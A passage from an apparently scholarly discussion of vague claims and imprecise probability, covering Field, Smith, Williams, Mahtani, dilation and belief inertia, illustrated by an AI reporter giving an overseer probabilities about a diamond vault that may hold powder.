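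Field wanted to solve a puzzle he credits to Timothy Williamson. Joe is either rich or not rich. If he is rich, it is a determinate fact that he is rich, and if he isn't, it is a determinate fact that he isn't. So there is a determinate fact about whether Joe is rich, and the same argument works for any question. Field keeps the first step, which is the law of excluded middle, and rejects the two conditionals. In his theory, someone who is certain that Joe is a borderline case has a degree of belief of 0 in the conjunction of the two conditionals.

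This solution needs an explanation of "determinately". Field argues that explaining it through admissible precisifications is circular, because the admissible precisifications are the ones that respect the cases to which a word determinately applies. He explains it through belief instead. On his account, someone treats a question as indeterminate when their degrees of belief in its two answers add up to less than 1. The circularity also affects the procedure for building sets, since anyone who lists readings must already be able to tell clear cases from unclear ones. People often can, so the circularity is a bigger problem for a definition of indeterminacy than for a reporting format.

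Field's degrees of belief obey the laws of Dempster–Shafer belief functions, which Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to vagueness. For any two claims B and C, these laws require that

Bel(B or C) ≥ Bel(B) + Bel(C) − Bel(B and C)

In ordinary probability, the two sides are equal. For the powder, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0 + 0 − 0. Field adopts only this part of Shafer's work. Most of the rest is about combining belief functions, which Field thinks is irrelevant to vagueness.

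Lower probabilities, like Field's degrees of belief, can give a claim and its negation values that add up to less than 1, so the two are easy to confuse. Field uses a case of ignorance to show how they differ. Let B be "this fair coin will land heads", and let R be an unrelated claim whose probability lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Let C be the claim that B and R are either both true or both false. B and C each have probability 0.5, whatever the probability of R. The lower probability of "B and C" is 0.1, and that of "B or C" is 0.7. Shafer's inequality would require the value for "B or C" to be at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. The lower probabilities of someone who is merely ignorant can therefore violate this inequality, which Field's degrees of belief always satisfy. For a person who is both ignorant and dealing with vague words, he suggests starting with a set of functions P and deriving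 one belief function from each.

According to Williams, the refusal to believe either answer comes from a view about truth and logic. Suppose a sentence is true only if it is true on every admissible reading, and an argument is valid if it preserves this kind of truth. Then "the diamond is determinately in the vault" follows from "the diamond is in the vault". Nobody should be less confident of a valid argument's conclusion than of its premise. Anyone who knows about the powder has a degree of belief of 0 in the conclusion, so they should also have 0 in the premise, and by the same reasoning 0 in the premise's negation. A defender of sets can resist this by testing validity one reading at a time. On Reading A, it is true that the diamond is in the vault but false that it is determinately there, so the argument is invalid.

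The invented word "hails" gives a good reason not to report only belief in what is settled, since doing so would discard a number on which all the readings agree. Williams (2007) uses an early version of the example in the blog post *Degrees of belief and supervaluations*. Both readings give "the coin will land hails" a probability of 0.5, but Field's formula gives it 0, because there is no settled answer however the coin lands. The sentence "the coin will land hails, and it is indeterminate whether it will" also has probability 0.5 on each reading, although it is a contradiction for those who equate truth with truth on every reading.

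### A middle degree of belief

Many people would say that the diamond is sort of in the vault and put their degree of belief somewhere near the middle. Schiffer (2003) accommodates this reaction by distinguishing two kinds of partial belief. Standard partial belief ought to obey the laws of probability, while vagueness-related partial belief doesn't have to. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, explains that Schiffer considers the second a distinct attitude and bases his whole approach to borderline cases on it. Field (2016), in *Vagueness, partial belief, and logic*, attributes two theses to Schiffer: that vagueness is a psychological phenomenon, and that it is indeterminate whether classical logic applies where vagueness matters. Because of the second thesis, Schiffer's view doesn't supply a clear value for the last column of the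 table.

There is some reason to exempt borderline cases from the laws of probability. Suppose you believe ten unrelated borderline claims to degree 0.5 each, such as that the powder is a diamond or that the guard is tall. The laws then limit your degree of belief that all ten are true to about 0.001. This makes sense for ten coin tosses, because ten heads in a row are rare. But if all ten borderline cases are in plain view, it is hard to say why all ten claims being true would be so unlikely.

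In a note to his 2000 paper, Field objects that Schiffer's two kinds of belief follow different laws and that neither is a special case of the other. This is a problem in the case of the first vault, which, before anyone opens it, has a 0.5 chance of holding an intact gem and a 0.3 chance of holding powder. The overseer needs to combine ordinary uncertainty with a borderline case, and two separate kinds of belief don't explain how to do that.

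Bradley (2016) discusses Nicholas J. J. Smith's theory and its competitors in *Vague Chance?*. In Smith's theory, a claim has a degree of truth between 0 and 1 in each world, and the right degree of belief is the expected degree of truth, the average over the worlds weighted by their probabilities. If "the diamond is in the vault" is half true of the powder, someone who has seen the powder should believe it to degree 0.5. For the unopened vault, the right degree of belief is the midpoint, 0.65.

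Smith's degrees of truth are also compositional, meaning that the degree of a compound sentence depends only on the degrees of its parts. "Not" subtracts the degree from 1, "or" takes the higher degree and "and" takes the lower. These rules make compounds easy to compute, but they give "the diamond is in the vault or it is not" a degree of only 0.5 when each half has degree 0.5.

Bradley tests the theories on an urn of 70 marbles. Ten are clearly red, 20 are clearly orange, and 40 are borderline between the two. Every marble is red or orange, and you draw one at random. If each borderline marble is red to degree 1/2 and orange to degree 1/2, Smith's method gives red a value of (10 + 20)/70 = 3/7 and orange 4/7. But it gives "red or orange" only 5/7, although that is true of every marble, and "red and orange" 2/7, although no marble can be both. Every probability function in the set gives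 "red or orange" 1 and "red and orange" 0, because each way of sorting the borderline marbles puts every marble in exactly one group. The set's values for red range from 1/7 to 5/7. Field's approach also gives the compounds 1 and 0, but it gives red only 1/7 and orange only 2/7.

A degree theorist could weaken the logic so that "Q or not Q" is no longer a logical truth. The numbers would then obey probability laws suited to the weaker logic. Smith prefers to keep classical logic, so on his theory some logical truths get less than 1. Bradley reports Smith's observation that people disagree about whether a borderline marble is clearly "red or orange", which somewhat weakens the objection to 5/7. It doesn't help with the 2/7 chance of drawing a marble that is both colours, which is the problem Fine raised with his pink and red blob.

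Drawing marbles repeatedly won't decide between the theories, because anyone tallying the red ones has to choose how to treat the borderline ones. Leaving them out of the tally gives frequencies like Field's numbers, and counting each as half a marble gives frequencies like Smith's.

### Treating vagueness as ignorance

The epistemic theory holds that "diamond" has a hidden exact boundary. If so, the powder either is the diamond or isn't, and we don't know which. Belief can then follow the ordinary laws of probability, with p for the claim, 1 − p for its negation and 1 for "one or the other". In Bradley's urn, drawing red has a single correct probability, somewhere between 1/7 and 5/7, but we can't know what it is. Andrew Bacon, in *Vagueness and Thought* (2018), also keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities for vague claims, but he locates vagueness in the claims themselves rather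 than in the words that express them.

The epistemic theory is simple, and it leaves both logic and probability unchanged. Field objects that it blurs the difference between questions whose answers we can't find and questions that have no answer. That difference has mattered in science. The physicists Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. Similarly, there could be facts about the inside of a black hole that we can never learn. Field finds it unbelievable that, once we know everything about Joe's money, there could still be a fact we can't learn about whether he is rich.

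Some epistemic theorists reply that the two kinds of ignorance differ, because the obstacle to learning about the black hole is physical, while the obstacle to learning whether Joe is rich is conceptual. Field answers that this is trivially true if it means only that nobody can know that a *borderline* case is rich, since "borderline" already means that the case isn't determinate. If it means that Joe's exact finances make knowledge conceptually impossible, the natural explanation is that, given those finances, there is no fact about whether he is rich, and an epistemic theorist can't accept that explanation.

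His historical example makes the hidden fact look even stranger. Before Newton, people said "heavier than" without distinguishing weight from mass. An object on the Moon can have more mass but less weight than an object on Earth. Their usage couldn't settle whether such an object was "heavier", because they applied the phrase almost only near the Earth's surface, where objects with more mass also weigh more. It is hard to believe that their phrase secretly stood for one of the two. Dorr similarly argues in *Vagueness Without Ignorance* that our reluctance to answer "Is a glass that is two-thirds full pretty full?" has nothing to do with ignorance, since even someone who knew all the relevant facts wouldn't want to say yes or no.

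An epistemic theorist who has to give a single probability that the powder is diamond could spread probability over the places where the hidden boundary of "diamond" might lie. Someone who thinks there is no such boundary can do the same arithmetic and treat the result as a weighted average of the readings.

### Where would the weights come from?

The average uses one probability distribution over worlds and another over readings. With w(s) for the weight of reading s, and p_s(Q) as before for the probability of a yes on that reading, the result is

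p(Q) = Σ_s w(s) · p_s(Q)

Williams develops a version of an idea that goes back to David Lewis, Hans Kamp and Dorothy Edgington. Like Iacona and Iaquinto, he adds up the weights of the readings on which a claim is true. He calls the total the claim's degree of determinacy. For the powder, this is the weight on Reading A. A person who knows a claim's degree of determinacy should believe the claim to the same degree. Belief that Harry is bald then rises smoothly as he loses hair. Logical truths still get 1 and contradictions get 0. But degrees of determinacy are not compositional, for the reason that Fine gave with his blob. Two sentences with a value of 0.5 can have a conjunction with a value of 0.5 or 0, depending on how they are related.

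Weights therefore avoid both the unchanging {0, 1} and Smith's trouble with excluded middle. They are easy to justify when the "readings" are possible futures, as in one of Williams's examples, because the objective chance of each future is a natural weight. It is less clear what the weights should measure when the readings are different meanings of a word.

When the list of readings is finite, Williams's simplest suggestion is to count them, which gives Readings A and B 0.5 each. But suppose we split Reading A into two versions, one that counts the diamond's material in any state and another that counts it only while it stays in one heap. Both versions count the powder in this vault, so the answer is now yes on two of the three readings. The value rises to 2/3 even though nothing about the vault or the use of "diamond" has changed.

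Infinite lists have a similar problem. Suppose the cut-off for calling a round stone "large" may be any diameter between 1 and 2 centimetres. A stone 1.5 centimetres across is large on half of this range. If we measure the same cut-offs by volume, they run from 1 to 8 units and the stone has a volume of 3.375, so it is large on only about 34% of the range. Williams is agnostic about whether any way of counting infinitely many readings is privileged. He also mentions weighting readings by how well they fit the facts that determine meaning, but admits that constructing such a measure is likely to be controversial.

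A different worry, from a commenter on Williams's 2007 post, is that if the weights are whatever an expert's degrees of belief would be, they can't also explain what those degrees of belief ought to be. Suppose an expert gives some tiny probability to a man with a billion hairs being bald. Readings on which he is bald must then be admissible, and if we weighted all readings equally, a man with a million hairs would be bald on most of them. To avoid this, we have to give the extreme readings very low weights, and the only apparent source for those weights is the expert's beliefs. Williams agrees that counting readings can't define the weights in general, and treats each reading's "degree of intendedness" as basic.

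Choosing a single probability arbitrarily may be acceptable for a person. In *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*, Schwarz points out that reason and morality leave people a wide choice of desires, and that nobody concludes from this that desires should be imprecise. A person may likewise be free to settle on a weight of 0.6 for Reading A and act on it. This argument is weaker for an AI reporter, because the overseer would inherit a choice that they didn't make and might not notice. Schwarz also advises against averaging a set of probability functions into one when a person's beliefs don't determine a single function, because the average misrepresents those beliefs.

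Matching belief to weights also has an odd effect on logic. Williams looks for a notion of validity on which a conclusion never has a lower degree of determinacy than its premise, and finds that one claim can then entail two others without entailing their conjunction. For example, the premise "the diamond is in the vault, and this is determinate to degree exactly 0.5" has degree 0.5 if the weight on Reading A is 0.5, and 0 otherwise. "The diamond is in the vault" never has a lower degree than this, and neither does "the diamond is not in the vault", so the premise entails each of them. But their conjunction is a contradiction, which always has degree 0, so the premise doesn't entail it. Williams argues that such failures don't seriously damage ordinary reasoning, but they are still a serious drawback of using a single number.

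An overseer can choose a format without settling the philosophical dispute. Anyone who has the world distribution and the answer on each reading can calculate the yes mass, which is Field's degree of belief. Someone who has weights for the readings can apply them, and an epistemic theorist can treat the readings as guesses about where the hidden boundary lies. None of these calculations can be reversed. A reported 0.5 for the powder could come from equal weights, a half-true sentence or ignorance of a boundary, and Field's pair of zeros doesn't show which readings disagree.

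### A vague claim or a vague credence

With the powder, the claim is vague, but the person is certain that the diamond's material is in the vault and that no intact gem is. A different kind of vagueness can affect credence, or degree of belief, even when the claim is clear. In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani uses the claim that her neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in her kitchen cupboard. A look in the cupboard would settle it, but nothing seems to settle whether your credence is 0.352 or 0.353. If forced to name a betting rate, you would pick one on a whim and could just as easily have picked another, whereas for a fair coin you would say 0.5 every time.

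The sardine and powder cases can both produce a set of numbers, but the numbers mean different things. In the sardine case, each one is a candidate for the number that describes your credence, so defining "sardines" more carefully wouldn't make your credence any more exact. In the powder case, each one is the answer to a different exact question, so thinking harder about your credences wouldn't settle whether powder is a diamond.

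Mahtani doesn't think we need sets to describe people like the sardine guesser. She keeps the orthodox theory, on which every rational person has one exact credence in each claim they consider, but treats the word "credence" as vague. Each precisification of the word gives you exactly one credence in the sardines, so "you have an exact credence" is true on every precisification, but there is no number for which "your credence is this number" is true on all of them. She concludes that we should abandon the theory that replaces a single credence function with a set, because the vagueness of "credence" already accounts for such people. Schwarz disagrees. He argues that if the facts don't settle which function represents someone's beliefs, any single function misses something about those beliefs, and a set represents them better.

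This dispute has limited bearing on reports about vague claims, because the numbers a reporter has printed are not vague, even if it is vague whether they match anything that deserves the name "credence". Mahtani's argument is also no reason to stop listing readings, since supervaluationists use such a list themselves, but it suggests a different way of interpreting the list. For the unopened first vault, an overseer could take "the probability is 0.8" to be true on Reading A and false on Reading B, and "the probability is at least 0.5" to be true on both, without supposing that the probability is itself a set.

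One of Mahtani's reasons for preferring her account concerns comparisons between believers, and it also applies to reporters. Suppose one reporter gives the claim about the first vault 0.8 on Reading A and 0.5 on Reading B, and another gives it 0.7 and 0.4. If each believer has a separate set, the theory needs an extra rule to determine who is more confident. Mahtani considers several, including one that requires the whole of one range to lie above the other. Under that rule, the first reporter would not count as more confident, because the ranges overlap. On her own account, a precisification covers everyone's credences at once, so we can compare believers within each precisification. We can compare the reporters within each reading in the same way. The first is more confident than the second on both readings, and is therefore more confident.

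The comparison depends on the labels. If the second reporter had given 0.4 on Reading A and 0.7 on Reading B, its unlabelled set would still be {0.4, 0.7}. But the first reporter would then be more confident that the material is in the vault and less confident that an intact gem is there. The overseer couldn't say which reporter was more confident about "the diamond" without choosing a reading.

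## Updating the set on evidence

Suppose a dust sensor in the first vault goes off. Powder is now more likely than before, so the values 0.8 and 0.5 for "the diamond is in the vault" are out of date, and the reporter has to revise them. The standard rule is to revise each probability function in the set separately. If p is one of the functions and E is the evidence, the new probability of a claim X is

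p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E)

Updating the set on evidence E means revising each probability function in it by conditionalisation, the usual way to revise a single function. The new set contains all the revised functions. It leaves out any function that gave E a probability of 0, because conditionalising it would require dividing by zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member learns E and revises her own opinion without consulting the others.

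The rule can widen the range of probabilities for a claim whatever the result of an observation, so you know before looking that your opinion will be less precise afterwards. This is called dilation, and some critics consider it a reason to give up credal sets. Philosophers and statisticians have mostly studied dilation in cases of ignorance, which work differently from cases of vague wording.

### How a range can widen

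Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, use an example from Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, in a way that may make the second result depend on the first. You know that each toss has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, but you know nothing about the direction or strength of any dependence. The probability that both tosses land heads could range from 0, if the second always differs from the first, to 1/2, if it always matches.

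You then learn that the second toss landed heads. Each function's new probability that the first toss landed heads is its earlier probability for two heads divided by 1/2. These new probabilities range from 0 to 1, although every function gave heads on the first toss a probability of exactly 1/2 before you learned the result. The range would also be 0 to 1 if the second toss had landed tails.

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. They proved that dilation occurs only if the functions in the set disagree about how the claim and the observation are related. For each outcome, any function at the bottom of the claim's new range must treat the claim and the outcome as negatively correlated, and any function at the top must treat them as positively correlated. In the example, the functions at the two ends are those on which the second toss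 always differs from the first or always matches it. If every function treats the observation as independent of the claim, there is no dilation.

The philosopher Roger White (2010) devised a more puzzling case. You know nothing about a claim X, so your probabilities for it range from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He then writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and you see it land with "X" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

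Let x be the probability that one of your functions gives to X. "X" can face up in two ways. Either X is true and the coin landed heads, with probability x/2, or X is false and the coin landed tails, with probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2. The coin landed heads only in the first case, so the new probability of heads is (x/2)/(1/2) = x. By the same reasoning, it is 1 − x if "not X" faces up.

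| Probability of X | Heads, before the toss | Heads, if "X" faces up | Heads, if "not X" faces up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the range for heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval, whichever sentence you see.

### Is dilation a defect?

White finds this result absurd, because seeing "X" should give you no evidence about the coin if you have no idea whether X is true. The philosopher James Joyce replies that the sentence is "highly evidentially relevant" even to someone who knows nothing about X. If you were sure that X was true, seeing it face up would prove that the coin had landed heads. The sentence is irrelevant only for a function that gives X a probability of exactly 0.5, and someone who knows nothing about X has no grounds for picking that function. A group of people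 with different exact opinions about X would also agree before the toss that the probability of heads was 0.5 and disagree after seeing the sentence, without any of them reasoning badly.

White's other objection relies on Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, roughly the idea that your present degree of belief should match what you expect it to be later. You know that your range for heads will soon be 0 to 1 whatever happens, so the principle seems to require that range now, even though you know the coin is fair.

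However, each function in the set obeys the principle, because the two sentences are equally likely to face up and the average of x and 1 − x is 0.5. The two later states also differ, although they give heads the same range. The function that gives heads 0.9 after "X" faces up gives it 0.1 after "not X" does. Joyce, like Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, concludes that a state of belief is the whole set of functions, and that the range for a single claim leaves part of it out. If the reflection principle applies to each function and not to that range, there is no inconsistency, but you are still less able to bet on heads than before the toss.

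That loss leads to a practical objection. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, a person with a single probability function can always expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before deciding. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with this result. Suppose a ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if White's coin landed heads. Before seeing the coin, you value the ticket at 0.5 and expect to gain 0.05 by buying it. If you buy only when every function favours buying, you will refuse the ticket after seeing either sentence, so you have a reason to pay up to 0.05 not to look.

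According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele (2016) suggest that Good's result can be partly salvaged for sets of probabilities. The example also depends on a cautious rule for buying tickets, and someone with the same set could follow another rule. Bradley examined several ways of measuring how informative a set is and found that the related criticism, that dilation leaves people "less informed", fails. After the toss, you have at least learned which sentence faces up.

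Pedersen and Wheeler think that Joyce and White are each half right. With a single probability function, two events are independent exactly when learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. With a set of functions, learning about one event can leave the range of probabilities for the other unchanged even if the events aren't independent. For example, a thick coin has a 0.3 probability of landing on its black side, 0.3 on its white side and 0.4 on its edge. Someone announces the colour after each of two tosses, but when the coin lands on its edge, he picks a colour for reasons you don't know. The probability that he announces black is between 0.3 and 0.7 for each toss, and hearing the colour for one toss doesn't change this range for the other. But the announcements may still depend on each other, since he may pick colours for the edge by looking at the other toss.

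Pedersen and Wheeler apply this distinction to a version of White's case that replaces X with a mystery coin, whose bias is unknown. You learn only whether the fair coin and the mystery coin match. They agree with Joyce that this news and the fair coin's result are dependent, but argue that you may still treat the news as irrelevant to the fair coin and keep your probability at 1/2. They support this with a bet in which, whenever the coins match, you guess whether the fair coin landed heads, winning one euro if right and losing one if wrong. If you always guess heads, an opponent who knows this can bankrupt you by choosing a mystery coin that favours tails. If you guess by tossing another fair coin, your expected loss is zero whatever the mystery coin's bias.

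Their proposal is coherent, but it gives up the rule of revising each function separately. If a function gives the mystery coin a probability β of landing heads, the rule gives the fair coin the same probability β once you know that the coins match. To keep the fair coin's probability at 1/2, you have to construct the set differently. The bet isn't decisive either, because a person whose range has widened to the whole interval can also guess by tossing a coin. Pedersen and Wheeler accept dilation for Walley's two tosses, where you don't know how the results are connected. They call dilation "proper" when the set correctly represents what you know about the connection, and "improper" otherwise.

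### One world distribution and several readings

In all these cases, the functions differ on facts about the world, such as how one toss affects another, whether X is true, or how a coin is biased. The functions in the vault's set differ only on what a word means. How much of the trouble with dilation remains for such a set?

Assume that all the readings share one world distribution m and that the evidence E is determinate, meaning that its description is equally true or false on every reading. "The dust sensor fired" is evidence of this kind. It has the same probability on every reading, so it changes m into the same new distribution m′ for all of them. The new probability of a yes to question Q on reading s is

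p_s(Q | E) = Σ_w m′(w) · v_s(Q, w)

The answers v_s(Q, w) stay the same, because evidence about the vault doesn't change what a reading of "diamond" means.

Under these assumptions, evidence therefore never makes the probability of a determinate claim imprecise, as it does for "heads" in White's coin example. "The vault contains powder" has the same answer on every reading in each world, so the sum is the same for every reading before and after the evidence.

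Questions in vague words can become more or less precise. Suppose an observation has several possible outcomes e, with probabilities P(e). On any one reading, the later probabilities of Q average back to the earlier one, when each outcome is weighted by its probability. Let t be the reading with the highest value before the observation, and b the reading with the lowest. Then

width before = Σ_e P(e) · [p_t(Q | e) − p_b(Q | e)] ≤ Σ_e P(e) · (width after e)

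The inequality holds because the gap between t and b after each outcome is at most the full width. So evidence about the vault never reduces the width on average, although a particular outcome may reduce it a lot.

When the readings are nested, the average width stays the same. The answer is yes under Reading A wherever it is yes under Reading B, so A still has the highest value and B the lowest after every outcome. The width is therefore always the gap between A and B, and the inequality becomes an equality. This also rules out dilation, since the width can't grow after every outcome if its average stays the same.

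For example, suppose the dust sensor fires with probability 0.1 if the gem is intact, 0.1 if it is gone and 0.9 if it is powder. The probability that it fires is then 0.5·0.1 + 0.2·0.1 + 0.3·0.9 = 0.34. If it fires, the probability of an intact gem falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.34, or about 0.15, and the probability of powder rises from 0.3 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79.

| | Before | Sensor fires (0.34) | Sensor doesn't fire (0.66) |
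|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A (material) | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Reading B (intact gem) | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Width | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The average width afterwards is 0.34·0.79 + 0.66·0.05, which is 0.3 apart from rounding. The set widens sharply if the sensor fires, because the vault then probably contains powder, the one thing the readings disagree on. If the sensor doesn't fire, powder is unlikely and the readings almost agree.

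The same result holds for a range of cut-offs. For the man whose height may be anywhere from 170 to 190 centimetres, the probabilities ran from 0.25 to 0.75. If you learn that he is above 180, they run from 0.5 to 1, and if you learn that he is below 180, they run from 0 to 0.5, so the width of the interval stays at 0.5 either way.

### Crossing readings

When readings cross, the one with the highest value after one outcome can have the lowest after another, and the set can then widen whichever outcome you observe. In the example of the vault that might hold a perfect copy, Readings A and B both give 0.7. Suppose someone tests whether the diamond's original material is in the vault, which has probability 0.7. If it is, Reading A gives 1 and Reading B gives 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If it isn't, Reading A gives 0 and Reading B gives 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. The single value 0.7 therefore becomes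 {0.71, 1} if the material is there and {0, 0.67} if it isn't.

Each outcome widens the set, but this isn't dilation by Pedersen and Wheeler's stricter definition. They require the old range to lie strictly inside the new one after every outcome, and 0.7 is just below 0.71, the lower end of one of the new ranges. Their definition would be met by a sensor that always fires if the vault contains powder, never fires if it contains the copy, and fires half the time otherwise. If it fires, Reading A gives 0.9 and Reading B gives 0.5. If it doesn't, Reading A gives 0.5 and Reading B gives 0.9. Either way, the set is {0.5, 0.9}, and the old value of 0.7 lies strictly inside its range.

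The most extreme example is Williams's word "hails", which can be read as "heads" or "tails". Before the coin lands, both readings have probability 0.5. Once you see how it landed, one reading has probability 1 and the other has probability 0, so the set is {0, 1} whether you saw heads or tails.

This widening doesn't mean the question has become more indeterminate. The indeterminate mass, the probability that the facts leave the question unsettled, was 1 for "hails" from the start. In the vault with the copy, it was 0.4. After the test for the original material, it is either 0.2/0.7 or 0.2/0.3, depending on the result, and the average weighted by the probability of each result is still 0.4. The mass is the probability of a fixed group of worlds, so its average after determinate evidence always equals its earlier value.

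Adding the strictest and laxest readings, where the wording allows them, both repairs the interval and prevents dilation. In the vault with the copy, these readings give 0.5 and 0.9. After the test, the full range is 0.71 to 1 (width 0.29) if the material is there and 0 to 0.67 (width 0.67) if it isn't. The weighted average of these widths is 0.4, the same as the width before the test.

There are no such readings to add for "hails", but labels help. The reports "heads: 1, tails: 0" and "heads: 0, tails: 1" differ, although both sets are {0, 1}. Joyce's reply to White depended on a similar difference between two states with the same range, and here the overseer can see the difference in the labels.

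### Learning a vague sentence

White's coin doesn't cause dilation if X is determinate and there is no ignorance, meaning that all the functions share one world distribution. They then give X the same probability x, so the probability of heads after "X" faces up is exactly x on every reading. Dilation in his case therefore requires either functions with different world distributions or vague evidence.

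Suppose X is "the powder is the diamond", and someone tells you, "The coin landed heads if and only if X is true." If you accept this as evidence and condition on it within each reading, the probability of heads becomes 1 on Reading A and 0 on Reading B. "Heads" is determinate, yet its probability has gone from 0.5 to {0, 1}. Being told that the sentence is false would have the same effect, with the two values swapped.

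In a less artificial example, a guard at the first vault says, "The diamond is in there." Suppose the reporter treats the sentence as true on each reading. On Reading A, it rules out only the world where the gem is gone, while on Reading B it also rules out the world with powder. The probability that the vault contains powder therefore changes from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, on Reading A and to 0 on Reading B. The reporter is now imprecise about whether there is powder in the vault, a plain physical question, because the two readings of the guard's words led to different distributions over worlds.

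The remedy is to condition on the guard having said it. Suppose he would say it with probability 0.9 if the gem is intact, 0.05 if it is gone and 0.4 if it is powder. Multiplying each of these by the probability of the corresponding world gives 0.45, 0.01 and 0.12, which add up to 0.58. The new probability of powder is 0.12/0.58, or about 0.21, on both readings.

White's coin works the same way if the sentences are really written on it. Someone had to decide which sentence to write on the heads side, and which one he wrote there is a determinate fact even if X is indeterminate. The world distribution gives a probability that "X" is on the heads side, and once "X" lands face up, the probability of heads equals that number on every reading. A reporter can't avoid vague testimony, but it can treat the words as events in the world, and then the results about determinate evidence apply. It has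 to estimate what the speaker would say in borderline cases, and these estimates may be poor. If several estimates are equally reasonable, the spread between them reflects ignorance and belongs with the distributions rather than the readings.

### What more data does to ignorance

When a set represents ignorance, more data usually narrows it. Lyon describes starting with a very wide range for the probability that a coin of unknown bias lands heads, then narrowing it through repeated tosses. But new evidence can also widen a set, even without dilation. If a friend says that an urn of 100 balls contains between 30 and 60 blue ones, your range for the probability of drawing blue might narrow from 0–0.7 to 0.3–0.6. If a more reliable friend then convinces you that the first one was lying, the range widens again.

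The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley published in 1996, gives an exact formula for the narrowing. Each function in the set behaves as if it had already seen s imaginary tosses, with a fraction r of them landing heads. The number s is the same for every function, and r takes every value between 0 and 1. After N real tosses, n of which landed heads, a function gives the next toss a probability of heads of

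(n + s·r) / (N + s)

The range therefore runs from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s), and its width is s/(N + s). If s is 2, the width is 1 before the first toss, 0.2 after eight tosses and 0.02 after 98. If six of the first eight tosses land heads, the range is 0.6 to 0.8. How fast the range narrows depends on s, which has to be chosen because the data don't determine it.

No such formula applies to the first vault. If a second dust sensor of the same kind also fires, independently of the first given what the vault contains, the set widens from {0.15, 0.94} to about {0.02, 0.99}, because powder is now almost certain. Once evidence identifies the contents, the set is {1} for an intact gem, {0} for an empty vault and {0, 1} for powder. The overseer initially assigns probability 0.3 to complete information leaving a width of 1 and 0.7 to it leaving a width of 0, so the expected width is again 0.3.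 A wide set may be exactly right after a thorough inspection of the vault, whereas a wide range after a thousand tosses of an ordinary coin would suggest that something had gone wrong.

### Can a set be too wide to learn?

Sets that represent ignorance can also fail to narrow when they should. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one in ten is. You have no idea which, so you start with every probability from 0 to 1 for "all green". If a function gives that hypothesis a probability of p, then after you draw one green marble, its new probability is

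p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

A function that started at 0.5 rises to 0.91, and one that started at 0.01 rises to 0.09. But the set still contains every value from 0 to 1, because for any new value, some function started low enough to end up there. Rinard points out that this would still be true after drawing four billion green marbles in a row, with replacement. Removing 0 and 1 from the initial range doesn't help.

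Philosophers call this belief inertia. It didn't trouble Walley, who considered sets that contain every value "rather trivial models" with little practical use, and thought that sets containing nearly every value can still lead to reasonable results. For Rinard's urn, a starting range of 0.01 to 0.99 narrows to roughly 0.91 to 0.99999 after three green marbles. The imprecise Dirichlet model starts with almost every value for the next toss, but avoids inertia because the fixed number s limits how slowly any function can change in response to the data. Another proposal is to drop functions that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has yet worked this out precisely. It also reports Aron Vallinder's suggestion (2018) that inertia is quite a general problem, so excluding the completely uninformative set may not be enough.

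Further inspection won't change the set {0, 1} for a vault that certainly contains powder, but this isn't the same problem, because there is nothing left for an inspection to discover. If the overseer is merely very confident that the vault contains powder, evidence affects the set in the normal way. Suppose powder has a probability of 0.999, and an intact gem and an empty vault have 0.0005 each. Reading A gives 0.9995 and Reading B gives 0.0005. Suppose a new test then produces a result that is a million times more likely if the gem is intact than in either of the other worlds. The probability on Reading B rises to about 0.998 and the probability on Reading A stays close to 1, so a set that was almost {0, 1} is now close to {1}.

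Inertia arises because a set contains functions that assign ever more extreme probabilities to claims about the world. The functions for the vault all assign the same probabilities to such claims, however many readings there are. If they all give powder a probability of exactly 1, no evidence can change it, but a reporter with a single probability function would have the same problem.

Rinard also argues that complete ignorance doesn't justify the full range. In her example, you know that one urn, GREEN, contains only green marbles, and you know nothing about the colours in another, MYSTERY. You should clearly be more confident of drawing green from GREEN than from MYSTERY. On the supervaluationist interpretation of sets that she assumes, this means that every function must give green a higher probability for GREEN than for MYSTERY, so the range for MYSTERY can't include 1. A third urn has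 a million marbles, all green except one, and you should also be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from MYSTERY. Every function must therefore give green a probability below 0.999999 for MYSTERY, which also rules out a range that excludes only 0 and 1.

The same comparison seems to raise a problem in the powder case. Many people would say that "the marble drawn from GREEN is green" is a safer claim than "the diamond is in the vault". But Reading A gives both a probability of 1, so the overseer isn't more confident of the green marble on every reading.

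Rinard's premise is that you should be nowhere near certain about MYSTERY because you have no information about its marbles. The overseer knows exactly what is in the vault, so that reason doesn't apply to the diamond. If Reading A is admissible, "the diamond's material is in the vault" deserves complete confidence, and 1 is the correct value for that reading. It is certain on every reading that the marble is determinately green and that the diamond is not determinately in the vault, which can explain why the green marble feels safer. Someone who thinks confidence in the vague claim itself should be lower has a reason to prefer Field's theory, which gives it a degree of belief of 0, but that reason doesn't come from Rinard's argument about ignorance.

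Rinard's objection would still count against a reporter that used {0, 1} because it knew nothing about the vault. Her conclusion limits which world distributions a reporter may include, and the readings need a separate justification.

### Learning what the overseer meant

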